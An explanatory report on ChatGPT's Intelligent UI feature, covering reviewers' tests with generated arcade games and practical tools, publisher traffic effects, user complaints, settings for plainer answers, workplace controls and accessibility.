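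The report doesn't show whether each answer sends fewer people to its sources. If the number of conversations doubled and referrals rose by 20%, websites would get more visitors, but referrals per conversation would fall by 40%. The report also covers AI services in general, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in referrals from ChatGPT. Its compilers had stopped comparing AI used for search with search engines because they could no longer do so reliably. People now use the same chatbot to look things up, write emails and plan dinners, and only some of those conversations would have led to a website.

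Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported on 16 November that ChatGPT's citations of some large publishers had fallen by as much as 90%, although the publishers' positions in Google's results were stable. Crowe compared the drops to the effects of a core update, a broad change in how Google ranks pages that can remove much of a site's traffic overnight. The comparison suggests that ChatGPT had changed how it selects sources. The 90% figure describes the worst cases, so it doesn't show what happened to a typical publisher.

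Karo had instead expected citations to survive and readers to stop needing them. A publisher that ChatGPT no longer cites loses the visit whether the answer is a chart or three paragraphs of text. Crowe's figures therefore point to a serious problem for publishers but are poor evidence about Intelligent UI. A site owner could test whether interactive answers are taking visitors away by looking at pages that ChatGPT still cites as often as before, with working tags, and checking whether clicks have fallen more on the calculators than on the articles.

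## A reviewer's test with five classic arcade games

The predictions about software companies and websites all assumed that ChatGPT's generated tools work. Becca Caddy, a writer for the technology site TechRadar, tried the feature on games, probably the hardest thing OpenAI had advertised. In *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation* (21 October 2026), Caddy asked for playable versions of Snake, Tetris, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Pong, and then for a reinvention of each. All five familiar games worked at the first attempt. The reinventions of Snake, Tetris and Pac-Man were fun too, but ChatGPT first produced the new Snake as code that Caddy couldn't play, and the new Pac-Man broke a rule in the prompt.

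OpenAI had included a game among its launch examples, which made games an obvious thing to test. Лазовский, in *В ChatGPT появился «умный интерфейс» с калькуляторами и мини-играми прямо в чате*, a launch report for the Russian site Лайфхакер, describes the example as a simple retro game. People could already play some games in ChatGPT. Engadget's *It runs Doom* describes an app by the software engineer Chris Nager that opened the 1990s shooter inside ChatGPT when the user typed "play Doom". Nager had prepared that app in advance around an existing game, whereas Intelligent UI has to produce the game itself.

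### The familiar versions

Each of the first prompts was a single sentence, such as "Build me a fully playable version of Pong inside this conversation." They left the controls, scoring and look of each game to ChatGPT.

Even a simple arcade game has to do more than a bill splitter, which does one sum when the user taps. In Snake, the program must move the snake several times a second, whether or not the player presses anything. After each move, it checks whether the head has hit a wall or the snake's body. When the snake eats, the program adds a segment and puts new food on an empty square. A Tetris program must also check whether a falling block has room to turn, and when a row fills up, remove it and lower everything above it.

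For this reason, Caddy expected Tetris to be buggy, but the controls were responsive and the block-stacking worked from the start. Snake was instantly recognizable, fun for a couple of games, and had a speed slider. Pong offered easy, normal and hard settings. ChatGPT added these useful controls without being asked. Space Invaders looked and played like the original. The Pac-Man game, which ChatGPT renamed Maze Muncher, responded quickly and had the familiar collecting and chasing.

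The timers that drive these games evidently worked. In another review, *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (Pathak, 2026), the timer in a coffee-brewing guide stayed broken even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole guide. Snake can't move without some kind of timer, so the fault was probably in that guide and not in the feature's ability to keep time.

### The reinventions

The second prompts were much more demanding. Caddy asked for a neon cyberpunk Snake with moving obstacles, power-ups and a speed increase every five points. Tetris had to change its rules whenever the player cleared a line, and Space Invaders had to let the player negotiate with the aliens as well as shoot them. Pac-Man had to become a haunted 1980s arcade, and Pong had to introduce a random change after every point, such as splitting the ball in two or shrinking the paddles.

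Tetris was the clearest success. Caddy had suggested that ChatGPT might rotate the board, add odd block shapes or give the player powers that destroy part of the grid. The rules did change, and the game became less predictable but was still playable. This is a good result, because new rules can easily conflict with the old ones. If the board turns on its side, for example, the program needs a rule for whether landed blocks fall again. The review doesn't list which twists appeared, though, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT attempted the difficult ones.

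ChatGPT named its new version of Space Invaders "First Contact", a title Caddy loved after several games with "chaos" or "chaotic" in their names. Between rounds, the player was supposed to negotiate and make decisions that could unlock weapons, stop the invasion or make the next attack worse. Caddy never got past the first level, and so couldn't judge the negotiations or confirm that they existed.

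Caddy blamed a lack of skill at fighting aliens, but the ordinary version had caused no such trouble, and the new one may have been too hard. Game developers usually watch other people play the opening levels and adjust the difficulty before a release, but nobody had played First Contact before Caddy. Asking ChatGPT for an easier first level, or for a version that began at the second round, might have shown whether the rest of the game worked.

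In the haunted maze game, the player was a little ghost hunter, and every ten orbs collected should have triggered a surprise, such as shifting walls, a new passage or an extra ghost. Instead, the surprises began immediately. Caddy still found the game quick, easy to control and "genuinely fun to play", and wrote that ChatGPT had handled the request well.

There is a common programming slip that would produce this result. To trigger something at every tenth orb, a program can divide the number of orbs by ten and check that nothing is left over:

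orbs mod 10 = 0

The condition is true at 10, 20 and 30, but also at 0, before the player has collected anything. A game that checks it many times a second would set off one surprise after another as soon as it starts. This is a guess, because the review doesn't include the game's code. The model may equally have left out the counter.

Only the person who wrote the prompt would have noticed the error in the maze. It hardly matters in a game, and the early surprises may even have made this one more exciting, but the same error would ruin a savings calculator. The neon Snake game had a similar rule, that the speed was supposed to increase every five points. Caddy enjoyed the game's new mechanics but doesn't say whether it followed this rule, which is difficult to check while steering around moving obstacles.

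### Code in place of a game

ChatGPT first gave Caddy only the code for the neon Snake game. Caddy then asked whether it could make the game directly playable in the conversation, and it did.

The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT chose the wrong format. People have long asked chatbots to write programs, and code is the right answer for a programmer who wants to put a game on a website. A long list of obstacles, power-ups and speed changes reads like instructions to a programmer, so the model may have treated it as a request for code.

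The wording of the prompt could also have mattered. Four of Caddy's five opening prompts said the game should run inside the conversation. But the prompt for Space Invaders asked only for "a fully playable retro arcade game", and Caddy reports no difficulty with it, so leaving out that instruction doesn't always lead to code. Someone would have to send the neon Snake prompt many times, with and without the instruction, to find out how much difference it makes.

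A user who knows that ChatGPT can reformat an answer on request can fix the problem with one sentence. Someone who has never heard of Intelligent UI may see a page of code and conclude that ChatGPT can't make games. People with some programming experience, who need the feature least, could save the code and run it elsewhere.

The episode suggests that ChatGPT probably makes games by writing a program and combining it with ready-made controls such as the speed slider. Buttons and sliders from a component library are enough for a bill splitter, but they can't describe how a snake moves. OpenAI might also keep a catalogue of finished games, as it does with some lessons, but while that could explain the ordinary Snake, it doesn't explain well a neon version with moving obstacles that first appeared as code.

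Older models could write such programs too. Digital Trends' *GPT-4 created a playable version of Pong in under 60 seconds* reported in March 2023, a day after GPT-4's release, that Pietro Schirano, a designer at the financial company Brex, had used it to make a working Pong. Later, a user, Peter Theill, had GPT-5 make ten simple games, including Pong, Snake and Tetris. Nine worked from a single prompt, while Tetris needed a second prompt to redo the implementation.

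Theill's prompts show how much work has since moved from the user to the model. The Pong prompt has more than 70 words and specifies the keys for each paddle, the scoring, a pause button and a restart button. It also specifies a single HTML file, which the player then has to open in a browser. Caddy's prompt for Pong has eleven words, and the game opened in the chat. Caddy's Tetris also worked at once, while Theill's had not, but one attempt with each model is not enough to show that GPT-6 is more reliable.

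### Famous games as a test

A long-standing objection to tests like this is that a language model's training data already contains the answers. Programmers have written Snake and Tetris thousands of times, often as an exercise, and have published much of the code. One participant in *Games built using AI and the Processing API*, a forum discussion among users of the Processing programming tools, argues that prompts amounting to "build Pacman" deserve only "limited admiration" for this reason.

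The objection is convincing for Caddy's first round, because making Pong is little evidence that a model could make a game that has never existed. The objection is weaker for the second round, because far fewer people, if any, have published a version of Space Invaders with peace talks.

Both faults Caddy found were in the second round, which fits the idea that ChatGPT does worse when it has less to imitate. But the second-round prompts also contained many more rules, so there were more chances to miss one. A better experiment would separate the two explanations by comparing chess, which is as famous as Pac-Man but has a great many rules, with a newly invented game that has only two or three. If ChatGPT made a faultless chess game but made mistakes in the new one, novelty would be the problem.

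TechRadar's *I asked AI to recreate my classic 1980s platform game* comes closer to that experiment, though with a different product. Its writer found that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could make a classic arcade game in minutes, then asked it to recreate an amateur caveman game the writer had made in the 1980s. Claude got screenshots and a description of how the game worked, but it "failed miserably", according to the headline. Almost nobody has published code for that game. The writer also knew exactly how the caveman should jump, whereas Caddy would presumably have accepted any reasonable Snake, so the stricter standard may explain part of the failure.

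In August, before GPT-6 came out, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) went further, saying that current models could really only remake existing games and that original ones took many expensive prompts. By late October this was too pessimistic. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four games that Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, made in a few weeks with Claude Opus 5.5 without reading any of the code. Willison had thought that models could make things that looked like games but weren't fun, until the instruction "Make it a LOT more fun" worked. One of the games, Battle Drones, was already on its fourth version by then, so Willison put in considerably more effort than Caddy, who used two prompts per game. These results came from a different model, and GPT-6 in the Chat tab may not match them.

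Critics who compare a generated game with the original are harder to please. Haddick (2026) wrote a commentary for the games site Kotaku titled *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse*. It concerns Astra, which doesn't run Intelligent UI, but one could say the same of Caddy's first five games, and there is little need for another Tetris. The reinventions have a better claim to be useful, since Caddy couldn't have bought a haunted maze game with those rules.

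### One reviewer and one attempt

Other reviewers do not seem to have tested Intelligent UI with games, so most of what is known about this use comes from Caddy, who reports one attempt at each familiar game. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so another user might get a version of Snake in which the snake can pass through walls.

A short calculation shows how little five successes prove about reliability. Suppose that one game in four failed, which would annoy most users. The chance that five in a row would work is

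0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

or almost one in four. Caddy's results therefore rule out a feature that usually fails, but they are quite compatible with one that fails often. Brief play also misses faults that appear late, such as a Snake that crashes when there is almost no empty space left for food.

The review doesn't compare ChatGPT with a rival either, although some were available. Tom's Guide's *Google Playground lets you create games with no coding experience* describes a reviewer's first game with one of them. Running the same ten prompts in both products would show whether ChatGPT is unusually good at this or whether other products can make games like Pong just as easily. Caddy also credits the games to GPT-6 without specifying Sol or Luna.

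Caddy's verdict is clearly favourable if the standard is fun, which is reasonable for a game. Fun is a much less suitable standard for a budget or a travel plan, where the user needs every rule to hold. Two and a half weeks later, Caddy (2026) turned to six more practical tools in *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*.

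## Reviewers' tests with practical tools and everyday questions

Several reviewers tried Intelligent UI on everyday tasks in areas such as money, travel and cooking in the month after the launch. They mostly praised tools that people need once, such as a calculator for a job offer or a plan for a short trip. Tools for repeated use did much worse because ChatGPT didn't update the information in them or save what the user had typed.

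The six tools in Caddy's TechRadar article of 7 November covered subjects from holiday planning to moral dilemmas. Caddy wanted to see whether ChatGPT could build something "genuinely helpful rather than just entertaining". The headline mentions custom apps in seconds and results that "surprised me", which sounds favourable but doesn't establish that the apps were helpful.

Three other writers published tests in the same week. Khamosh Pathak made four tools in a test for Android Authority, a site about phones and apps. Kim Komando, an American radio host who gives technology advice, made a calculator for a family decision and described it in Komando (2026), *Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture*. Baladis Koumpouras tried two tools in an article for the Greek site Techmaniacs, Koumpouras (2026), *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT δημιουργεί εφαρμογές στη στιγμή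 για όλους στην Ελλάδα* ("ChatGPT's free tool creates apps instantly for everyone in Greece").

| Tool | Reviewer | Result | Worth using again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-offer calculator | Komando | Worked | Yes, for other job offers |
| Bill splitter | Pathak | Worked | Yes, for people who dislike the existing apps |
| Telecom cost calculator | Koumpouras | Worked | Yes, with exact data |
| Interior decoration app | Koumpouras | Worked | Yes, with exact data |
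| Trip planner | Pathak | Worked | Found it useful |
| Coffee-brewing guide | Pathak | Timer broken, journal not saved | Only for single recipes |
| Formula 1 app | Pathak | Incomplete, did not update | Not in place of a real app |

All these tests predate GPT-6.2 Sol and concern the first GPT-6 models, though neither Pathak nor Komando specifies Sol or Luna.

### Calculators

Komando's sister wanted to know whether to accept an offer of weekend consulting work. ChatGPT first answered with a paragraph about work-life balance and long-term goals, which Komando calls "Lovely. Useless." Komando then asked for a calculator and got sliders for hours, pay, taxes and mileage. When they set the sliders to match the offer, the pay came to about $11 an hour, and the sister turned the job down.

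The offer was $30 an hour for two five-hour days, with about an hour's drive each way. Komando assumed taxes of 30% and $27.50 a day for gas and parking, and counted the driving as working time:

take-home per hour = (pay − taxes − costs) ÷ (hours worked + hours driven)

= ($300 − $90 − $55) ÷ (10 + 4) ≈ $11.07

ChatGPT could have stated this result in a sentence, but the sliders become more useful if the sister wants to negotiate. At the same tax rate, each extra dollar of hourly pay brings in $7 over the weekend, or 50 cents for each of the 14 hours. To take home $20 an hour, she would have to ask for about $48. If the client instead let her do all ten hours in one day, she would drive half as much and pay for one day's parking. Her take-home pay would then rise to about $15.21 an hour, the same gain as from a raise of about $8 an hour. Komando doesn't mention using the calculator this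 way, though it takes only a few slider adjustments.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the interface. In the prompt Komando recommends, the user asks for a calculator but also tells ChatGPT to include taxes, travel, drive time and other costs. The sister's original question apparently didn't mention these. A text answer to the more detailed prompt might also have given $11.07. A fair comparison would require sending ChatGPT the same details twice, once with a request for plain text and once for sliders.

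Komando also asks ChatGPT to put the formula under the calculator so the user can check it. This is good advice because the formula can reveal assumptions as well as mistakes. Komando's calculation, for example, applies tax to the full $300. If the sister could deduct her travel costs before tax, she would pay $73.50 instead of $90 and take home $12.25 an hour. The difference probably wouldn't have changed her mind, but it could for a longer job with higher costs.

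A correct formula on the screen doesn't guarantee that the sliders use it, since the model writes both the text and the calculation. Working through one case by hand, as Komando did, catches many errors but not all. For example, a calculator that always assumed four hours of driving would be right for the sister's two-day job but wrong for a three-day one. Moving each slider in turn and checking that the result changes by a sensible amount would reveal this error in about a minute.

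Pathak's bill splitter also worked. It appeared within a couple of seconds and let users add a tip, choose the number of people and set a custom split for friends who owe different amounts.

Pathak still wondered who the tool was for. Apple's Siri can start from a photograph of the bill and let people pick what they ordered, so nobody has to type in the prices. Pathak thought ChatGPT's version was a reasonable choice for people who don't want to use Apple's payment service or an app full of ads.

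The bill splitter was one of OpenAI's own launch examples, and OpenAI is unlikely to have advertised a tool that its models often got wrong. Komando's calculator for a weekend consulting job with parking costs was not an advertised example, so its success is better evidence of what the feature can do with a new request.

### Comparing telecom offers

Koumpouras tried the feature with Greek data, asking for a calculator to compare the cost of broadband offers from DEH Fiber and Telekom. Such offers are hard to compare by monthly price. Techmaniacs reported at the time that DEH was giving new customers 24 months of free telephony and three free monthly payments.

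Suppose one company charges €24 a month with the first three months free, and another charges €22 with no free months. Over two years, the first costs 21 × €24 = €504 and the second costs 24 × €22 = €528, so the first is cheaper despite its higher monthly price. Over three years, both cost €792, and after that the second is cheaper. A slider suits this comparison because the right choice depends on how long the customer stays. A table of monthly prices would lead many people to choose the wrong offer.

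Koumpouras judged the tests a success but recommended giving ChatGPT exact data if accuracy matters. Telecom prices change often, and a calculator that used last month's price would look just like one that used the current price. Entering current prices by hand avoids this problem, but the user still has to find the real price and the conditions in the small print, which is the tedious part of comparison shopping.

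Koumpouras also found the other tool, an interior decoration app, successful. A wrong measurement in such an app would be a much more serious fault than an ugly colour, because a user can see an ugly colour at once but may not discover that a sofa is too wide until it arrives.

### Plans and guides

Pathak liked the trip planner best for its content. Pathak asked ChatGPT to plan a three-day, food-focused trip to Goa, on India's west coast. It responded with three tabs and some questions about what Pathak wanted. Each day had a timetable with details of the places, suggestions for what to order and boxes to tick off.

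Pathak particularly liked ChatGPT's questions about which areas to visit and what to do there. ChatGPT then refined the plan and offered a budgeting tool for two people. A chatbot can ask the same questions in plain text, so some of the credit belongs to the conversation rather than the layout. But tapping a few options is easier than writing a paragraph about your tastes, so people may answer more questions. Seeing a first plan before answering also helps, because many travellers only discover that they dislike early starts when they see one on the timetable.

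Pathak reviews only the plan, not a holiday that followed it. Pathak doesn't describe checking whether the restaurants were open at the suggested times or how long it takes to get from one to the next. Mistakes about either could spoil a day in Goa, and tabs and tick boxes don't prevent them. Pathak doesn't mention a map either, although OpenAI had advertised maps for road trips. A map would have made it easier to notice a long drive between stops, such as an hour from the morning's market to lunch.

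The coffee guide was more ambitious. Pathak makes AeroPress or pour-over coffee every morning, usually with the same recipe. For beans that need a different one, such as a heavily fermented Colombian coffee, Pathak normally sends a photo of the coffee to Claude or Google's Gemini and asks for a recipe.

ChatGPT offered to build a whole coffee-brewing companion. It had presets for different coffees, controls for adjusting the recipe and a journal for tasting notes. Pathak found it impressive at first glance and liked the visual calculator and recipe steps, but the timer never worked and the journal kept entries only for the current session.

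Pathak didn't need most of the features that failed. Pathak originally wanted a recipe for an unusual coffee, and would consider asking ChatGPT for a one-off visual guide again. A phone already has a timer, and a notebook works better than a journal that disappears. ChatGPT would have made a better impression by offering less, especially since it couldn't save the journal it offered.

### Explanations and moral dilemmas

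OpenAI emphasized learning at the launch. Besides the bicycle, its examples included explanations of the central limit theorem and of how the economy works, Лазовский reports, with settings that users can change to see the effect. Pathak, Komando and Koumpouras concentrated on practical tools, and none of the tools they describe is a quiz or an explanatory diagram.

The central limit theorem would be a good subject for a reviewer because the right behaviour is known exactly. It concerns the averages of random samples. If someone repeatedly takes a large enough sample and writes down its average, those averages form roughly a bell-shaped curve, even when the individual values do not. For independent values with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of σ, the spread of the averages is

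σ ÷ √n

where *n* is the number of values in each sample. With σ = 10, the spread is 5 for samples of four and 2 for samples of 25. A reviewer could move a slider for the sample size and check that the curve becomes half as wide whenever the sample becomes four times as large.

A faulty diagram might show a bell curve that hardly changes, or one that is perfectly smooth even for samples of one. A student new to the theorem would probably not notice. Teaching is therefore a harder test than bill splitting, where most users have some idea of the right answer.

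Caddy's moral dilemmas raise a different problem, because there is no formula to check. If someone were deciding whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, ChatGPT could offer sliders for honesty, loyalty and the harm the news might do, then add them up to make a recommendation. Even if the arithmetic were correct, the recommendation could be arbitrary, because the model chose which considerations to include and how to weigh them. A tool that helped the person compare how each choice would affect the friend would probably be more useful than one that gave a score out of 100. Several paragraphs of text might be better than either tool in this case.

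### The articles in Tom's Guide

Tom's Guide published several articles in October and November whose headlines sound like tests of the new ChatGPT, but they are poor evidence about Intelligent UI. *I made ChatGPT-6 find the best character build*, from 18 October, is about choosing abilities and equipment for characters in three video games. Its writer, Elton Jones, came to regard ChatGPT as a "personal gaming coach". The article is presented as a test of ChatGPT as a strategist, so his praise is for the advice, which ChatGPT can give just as well in a list, and doesn't show that Intelligent UI produced a successful interface for any of the three games.

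A month later, *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt* (Caswell, 2026) described making a website to organize family life. Tom's Guide filed the article under ChatGPT Work, where Intelligent UI isn't available, so Caswell almost certainly wasn't using Intelligent UI.

Tom's Guide followed on 25 November with *ChatGPT just got a major GPT-6.2 upgrade*, also by Caswell, which presents five things to try as ways to do more with the new model. Good results could come from better reasoning or searching, so on their own they would be weak evidence about the interfaces.

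### Missing information and broken controls

Pathak's Formula 1 app had the clearest gaps. Pathak follows the sport through highlights and YouTube videos, and wanted an app with news, results and standings. ChatGPT made a sleek one that showed the next race, some news and part of the schedule. Pathak had to go to the official website for the full schedule or for any driver outside the top three.

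The information in the app may have been accurate, but it would have been useless to a fan of the driver in seventh place. The gaps were more annoying because the good design made the app look finished. Pathak doesn't mention asking for the complete standings. One more message might have produced them, since ChatGPT can easily make a table of some twenty drivers. But a user who has to ask for each missing part is doing some of the work that an app's designer would normally do.

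The coffee timer failed in a different way, because the control was there but did nothing. A broken timer is worse than none for someone making coffee, because they may pour the water and notice only half a minute later that the timer still reads zero.

ChatGPT gave Komando a paragraph when a calculator would have been more useful. This sometimes happens even when Intelligent UI is on, and Komando suggests replying, "Make this an interactive calculator." The Simple setting also reduces the number of visuals, though some can still appear. A reviewer who had chosen Simple and forgotten about it could easily conclude that ChatGPT was bad at recognizing when to build a tool.

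### Tools that don't last

The most common complaint was that the tools don't save their contents. Komando warns that the sliders start from zero in a new chat and suggests taking a screenshot of the result. This is a small nuisance for a calculator, since the sister could re-enter her seven or so numbers in less than a minute and had no reason to keep them after she turned down the job.

The same limitation made Pathak's coffee journal useless. People keep tasting notes so they can look up later what they liked, but the journal lost its entries at the end of the session. Pathak would rather use a dedicated app or take the time to have an AI write a proper program.

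The Formula 1 app had a related problem with outside information. According to a note at the bottom, the app would not update itself, so Pathak would have to run the prompt again the following week. ChatGPT had evidently collected the standings once and put them into the answer. In August, RuntimeWire had found a command in OpenAI's code for refreshing a panel after delivery. It is unclear what OpenAI uses the command for, but it did not keep Pathak's standings current.

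ChatGPT did at least include the note. Without it, Pathak might have opened the app after the next race and mistaken the old standings for current ones. A telecom calculator can also show outdated information, and its users have no schedule like a race calendar to remind them that prices may have changed.

Pathak also found no single list of the tools a user has made. This hardly matters for a bill splitter, since ChatGPT can make another in a couple of seconds, which is probably quicker than searching old conversations.

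Because of these problems, Pathak suggested "Interactive Answers" as a more realistic name. The interfaces were mostly tabs, tables and questions, which Pathak found helpful for organizing a lot of information and disappointing only as replacements for apps. Pathak had been using Claude for a share-portfolio dashboard and a budgeting tool, which were clunky but could be improved over time. Pathak therefore expected more from ChatGPT than someone who only wanted to split a bill would.

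Caswell's family website, which isn't a test of Intelligent UI, took about 15 minutes to make, compared with a couple of seconds for the bill splitter. Caswell describes it as a website "I'd actually use". A family calendar is only useful if it is still there next week and the rest of the family can open it. Fifteen minutes is not long to spend making one, but few people would spend that long working out who owes what for dinner.

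## What users said and how some turned the feature down

The reviewers set out to get interactive answers, whereas most people come across them by accident after asking ChatGPT an ordinary question, so their experience could be quite different. Accounts by ordinary users that give a date, a prompt and a result are hard to find, whether they praise Intelligent UI or complain about it, and whether they come from students, office workers or programmers. The best-documented case is probably radio host Komando's secondhand account of a sister who turned down a job after using a calculator.

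Ways to get plainer answers are much better documented. OpenAI lets users reduce the visuals but not remove them completely, and most paid plans offer more ways to avoid them than the Free plan does.

### Complaints about other parts of ChatGPT

Some complaints that seem to be about Intelligent UI are about other features. Users on OpenAI's developer forum, for example, have objected to Canvas, which opens a text or program in a separate editing area, and to writing blocks, which are small editable boxes inside an answer.

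In *Add Global On/Off Toggles for Canvas and Writing Blocks*, a user describes telling ChatGPT not to use either format unless asked, both in its memory and in the custom instructions it is supposed to follow in every conversation. ChatGPT still sometimes used the formats, especially for fiction, rewriting and other long texts. The user wanted an account-wide switch for each format.

The post may well predate Intelligent UI, but anyone who tries to ban charts the same way could have the same problem. The model receives custom instructions as text along with the question, and what it learned in training about when a format is useful can outweigh them. A switch can be stricter, because if OpenAI's software stops offering the model a slider, the model can't put one in the answer.

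Another user, in *Feature request*, complains that writing blocks slow down ChatGPT in desktop browsers, especially Chrome, and that the slowdown gets worse as a conversation grows. Interactive answers could cause similar trouble, because the browser has to keep the earlier calculators and charts working while the user adds more. There seem to be no measurements of this. Starting a new chat would probably help, but the numbers in the old calculators would not carry over.

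These posts show only that two people had these problems with other features, not how common the problems were or whether Intelligent UI has them too.

Intelligent UI is even easier to confuse with the redesigned ChatGPT phone app, which OpenAI began to release in November. In *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more*, Keverenge (2026) reports that users disliked the navigation, the cluttered lists of old chats and the loss of some customization options. Some also had trouble selecting a model or wanted an option to return to the old design. OpenAI acknowledged some of the feedback and hinted that it would bring back a separate button for starting a new chat.

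Someone who wrote "I hate the new ChatGPT UI" in early December could therefore have meant the menus, the interactive answers or both, so counting such posts would be nearly useless without reading each one. Trouble selecting a model is somewhat relevant to Intelligent UI, since only some models support it, but most of the other complaints would apply equally if every answer were plain text.

OpenAI had a partial answer to one of the reviewers' main complaints, that the tools don't save what people enter. Digital Matters' workplace guide, *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that some components keep their contents. A checklist, for example, can survive a refresh of the chat, but its ticks don't carry over to another chat. Someone packing for a holiday could close the browser halfway through and probably find the ticks still there the next day.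 That wouldn't have been enough for Pathak, who wanted a coffee journal to use every morning. The guide came out three weeks before Pathak's review, so it was not written in response.

### Why posts are a poor measure of opinion

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the launch, so a thousand people posting about Intelligent UI would be fewer than one user in a million. They probably wouldn't be typical users either, because people with strong views are more likely to post.

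If 10% of a million users disliked the feature, and one in 1,000 of them posted about it compared with one in 10,000 of the others, there would be 100 posts from people who disliked it and 90 from everyone else. More than half of the posts would be complaints, even though 90% of users had no objection. The bias can also go the other way, since people who enjoy new technology like to share a game they have just made. People who use the feature for something routine, such as splitting a restaurant bill, are unlikely to post about it.

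First-day reactions are also limited because many of the people who commented on 7 October could only have seen OpenAI's demonstrations. Free accounts were not due to get the feature until the 8th. These comments are evidence of whether the idea appealed to people. By 8 October, an Italian headline linked in Zazoom Social News' *Come togliere grafici e pulsanti dalle risposte di ChatGPT con GPT-6* (2026) had already raised the question of whether more interactive answers had been necessary. People can reasonably ask that after a demonstration, but they need longer to find out whether a tool saves them any time.

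Even careful users may not know which model gave an answer. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* says the menu shows only "GPT-6" whether the account uses Sol or Luna. Readers can usually work out the model if a post mentions the writer's plan, but many people have no reason to mention it. The shared label may also be why several reviewers didn't specify the model.

Intelligent UI needs GPT-6, and OpenAI's pages conflict on whether free accounts have that model. The release notes list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, but a help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna. The help page still describes GPT-6 as rolling out to paid accounts, so OpenAI probably hadn't updated it for the second stage of the rollout. Digital Matters and AI Toolbox both list GPT-6 Luna.

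As of early December, nobody seems to have published a survey of people who had used Intelligent UI, or any figures on its use. The 1.2 billion figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT for any purpose. OpenAI could report much more from its own records, such as how many answers contain an interface and how often people use the controls. If ChatGPT put a slider in 100 answers and people moved it in only four, most of the sliders were probably unnecessary. A high number would be harder to interpret, because people also move sliders out of curiosity or because the first result was wrong.

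The number of people who reduced the visuals would be useful too, but it would understate how many disliked them, because many users never open the settings and some who dislike a chart will scroll past it.

### How to get plainer answers

Guides to reducing the visuals appeared within days of the launch. Zazoom Social News summarized one on 16 October, under a headline about how to remove charts and buttons. The guides suggest that their writers expected some readers to want fewer visuals. But technology sites write instructions for almost every new feature, so the guides are weak evidence that many people were annoyed.

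The main options at the launch were:

| Option | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for plain text | Everyone | Quick, but may need repeating in a new chat |
| Write it in the custom instructions | Everyone | Covers new chats, but the model may not always comply |
| Turn off "Layout and visuals" | People using the website | Fewer visuals, but some remain |
| Select GPT-5.6 Sol | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise | No Intelligent UI, but an older model |
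| Select the Pro option | Pro, Business, Enterprise | No Intelligent UI, but limited use |

Users who want fewer visual elements can first try asking for that in the prompt. A specific request such as "Answer in two sentences, with no charts or buttons" is better than "Keep it simple", which the model could interpret as a request for a simple diagram.

OpenAI warns that turning off the "Layout and visuals" setting doesn't make ChatGPT text-only, and that some visuals may still appear. Zazoom Social News therefore overstates the setting's effect in its headline, although its summary correctly explains that users can only reduce the visuals. Zazoom and Komando both mention a choice called "Simple", whereas OpenAI describes turning the setting off. The control may have looked different in different ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI gives directions only for the website and doesn't say clearly whether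 the choice also affects answers in the phone app.

ChatGPT's older style settings probably won't stop it from building a calculator with Intelligent UI, but they may help people who find its answers too long or too busy. Users can choose "Less" for headings, lists and emoji, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* explains, or a base style such as "efficient", which makes answers shorter and more direct. OpenAI said that these settings change ChatGPT's tone and style but not what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, a new base style applies to existing conversations as well as new ones.

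Changing the model is the surest way to avoid Intelligent UI, but a subscriber who selects GPT-5.6 Sol also loses GPT-6's other improvements, including the shorter wait before an answer begins. The answers may not be completely plain either, since ChatGPT was already adding interactive charts to some of them in June. Using the Pro option for simple questions is wasteful because each question counts towards a limited allowance.

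Some subscribers avoided the feature without trying to. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" in the model menu to the new model, but kept people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name on that model. The older ChatGPT desktop apps for Windows and macOS don't support Intelligent UI at all. Two colleagues on the same plan could therefore ask the same question on the same day and not know why one got a chart and the other a paragraph.

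Free users and subscribers to Go, a paid plan, can't select GPT-5.6 Sol or the Pro option, so they have to rely on the website setting and on instructions to the model. This is the clearest documented difference between the plans for someone who dislikes the feature. No user seems to have published a good comparison of the same prompts on a free and a paid account, so it is uncertain whether Luna also makes worse interfaces than Sol, or makes them when they aren't needed.

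### Control at work

Digital Matters reported on 12 October that Enterprise administrators could turn off access to GPT-6 Sol, but that it had found no separate switch for Intelligent UI. According to OpenAI's help pages, administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts may control which models people can use, but the pages describe no switch for the interfaces alone.

Blocking GPT-6 Sol to get rid of charts is drastic, because employees lose the better model as well. It might also fail for employees who have more than one role. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says owners can allow a model for everyone or only for people with certain roles. In its instructions for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adds that one role can keep access open even if another turns it off. If GPT-6 Sol works the same way, an accountant whose "finance" role blocks the model would still have it through a "managers" role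 that allows it, so an administrator would have to check every role the accountant has.

An employer's settings also don't apply to the personal accounts that some employees use for work. Digital Matters points out that those accounts moved to GPT-6 too. An office that blocks the model could still receive budgets made with a calculator that ChatGPT built on an employee's free account.

The guide also warns that the tools "look finished and official" and tells staff to check the sums before using them in a budget or a memo to the board, which is probably more useful advice for most offices. A colleague who receives only a screenshot can't move the sliders or ask ChatGPT for the formula, so the person who made the calculator needs to check the sums.

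### Accessibility

Plain text may matter most to people who use a screen reader, software that reads a screen's contents aloud or sends them to a braille display. There don't seem to be any detailed accounts of using Intelligent UI with a screen reader. OpenAI's *Updating your visual experience on ChatGPT* covers contrast, colours and text size, but not screen readers or interactive answers.

A bill splitter could be hard for a blind person to use. Someone who can see the screen taps the minus sign beside the number of people and watches each person's share rise. A blind user needs the screen reader to announce what the button does, for example "one person fewer", because "minus" alone would be confusing if there were another minus button for the tip. The software also has to announce the new share after the user presses the button. Otherwise, the user hears nothing and may press it again.

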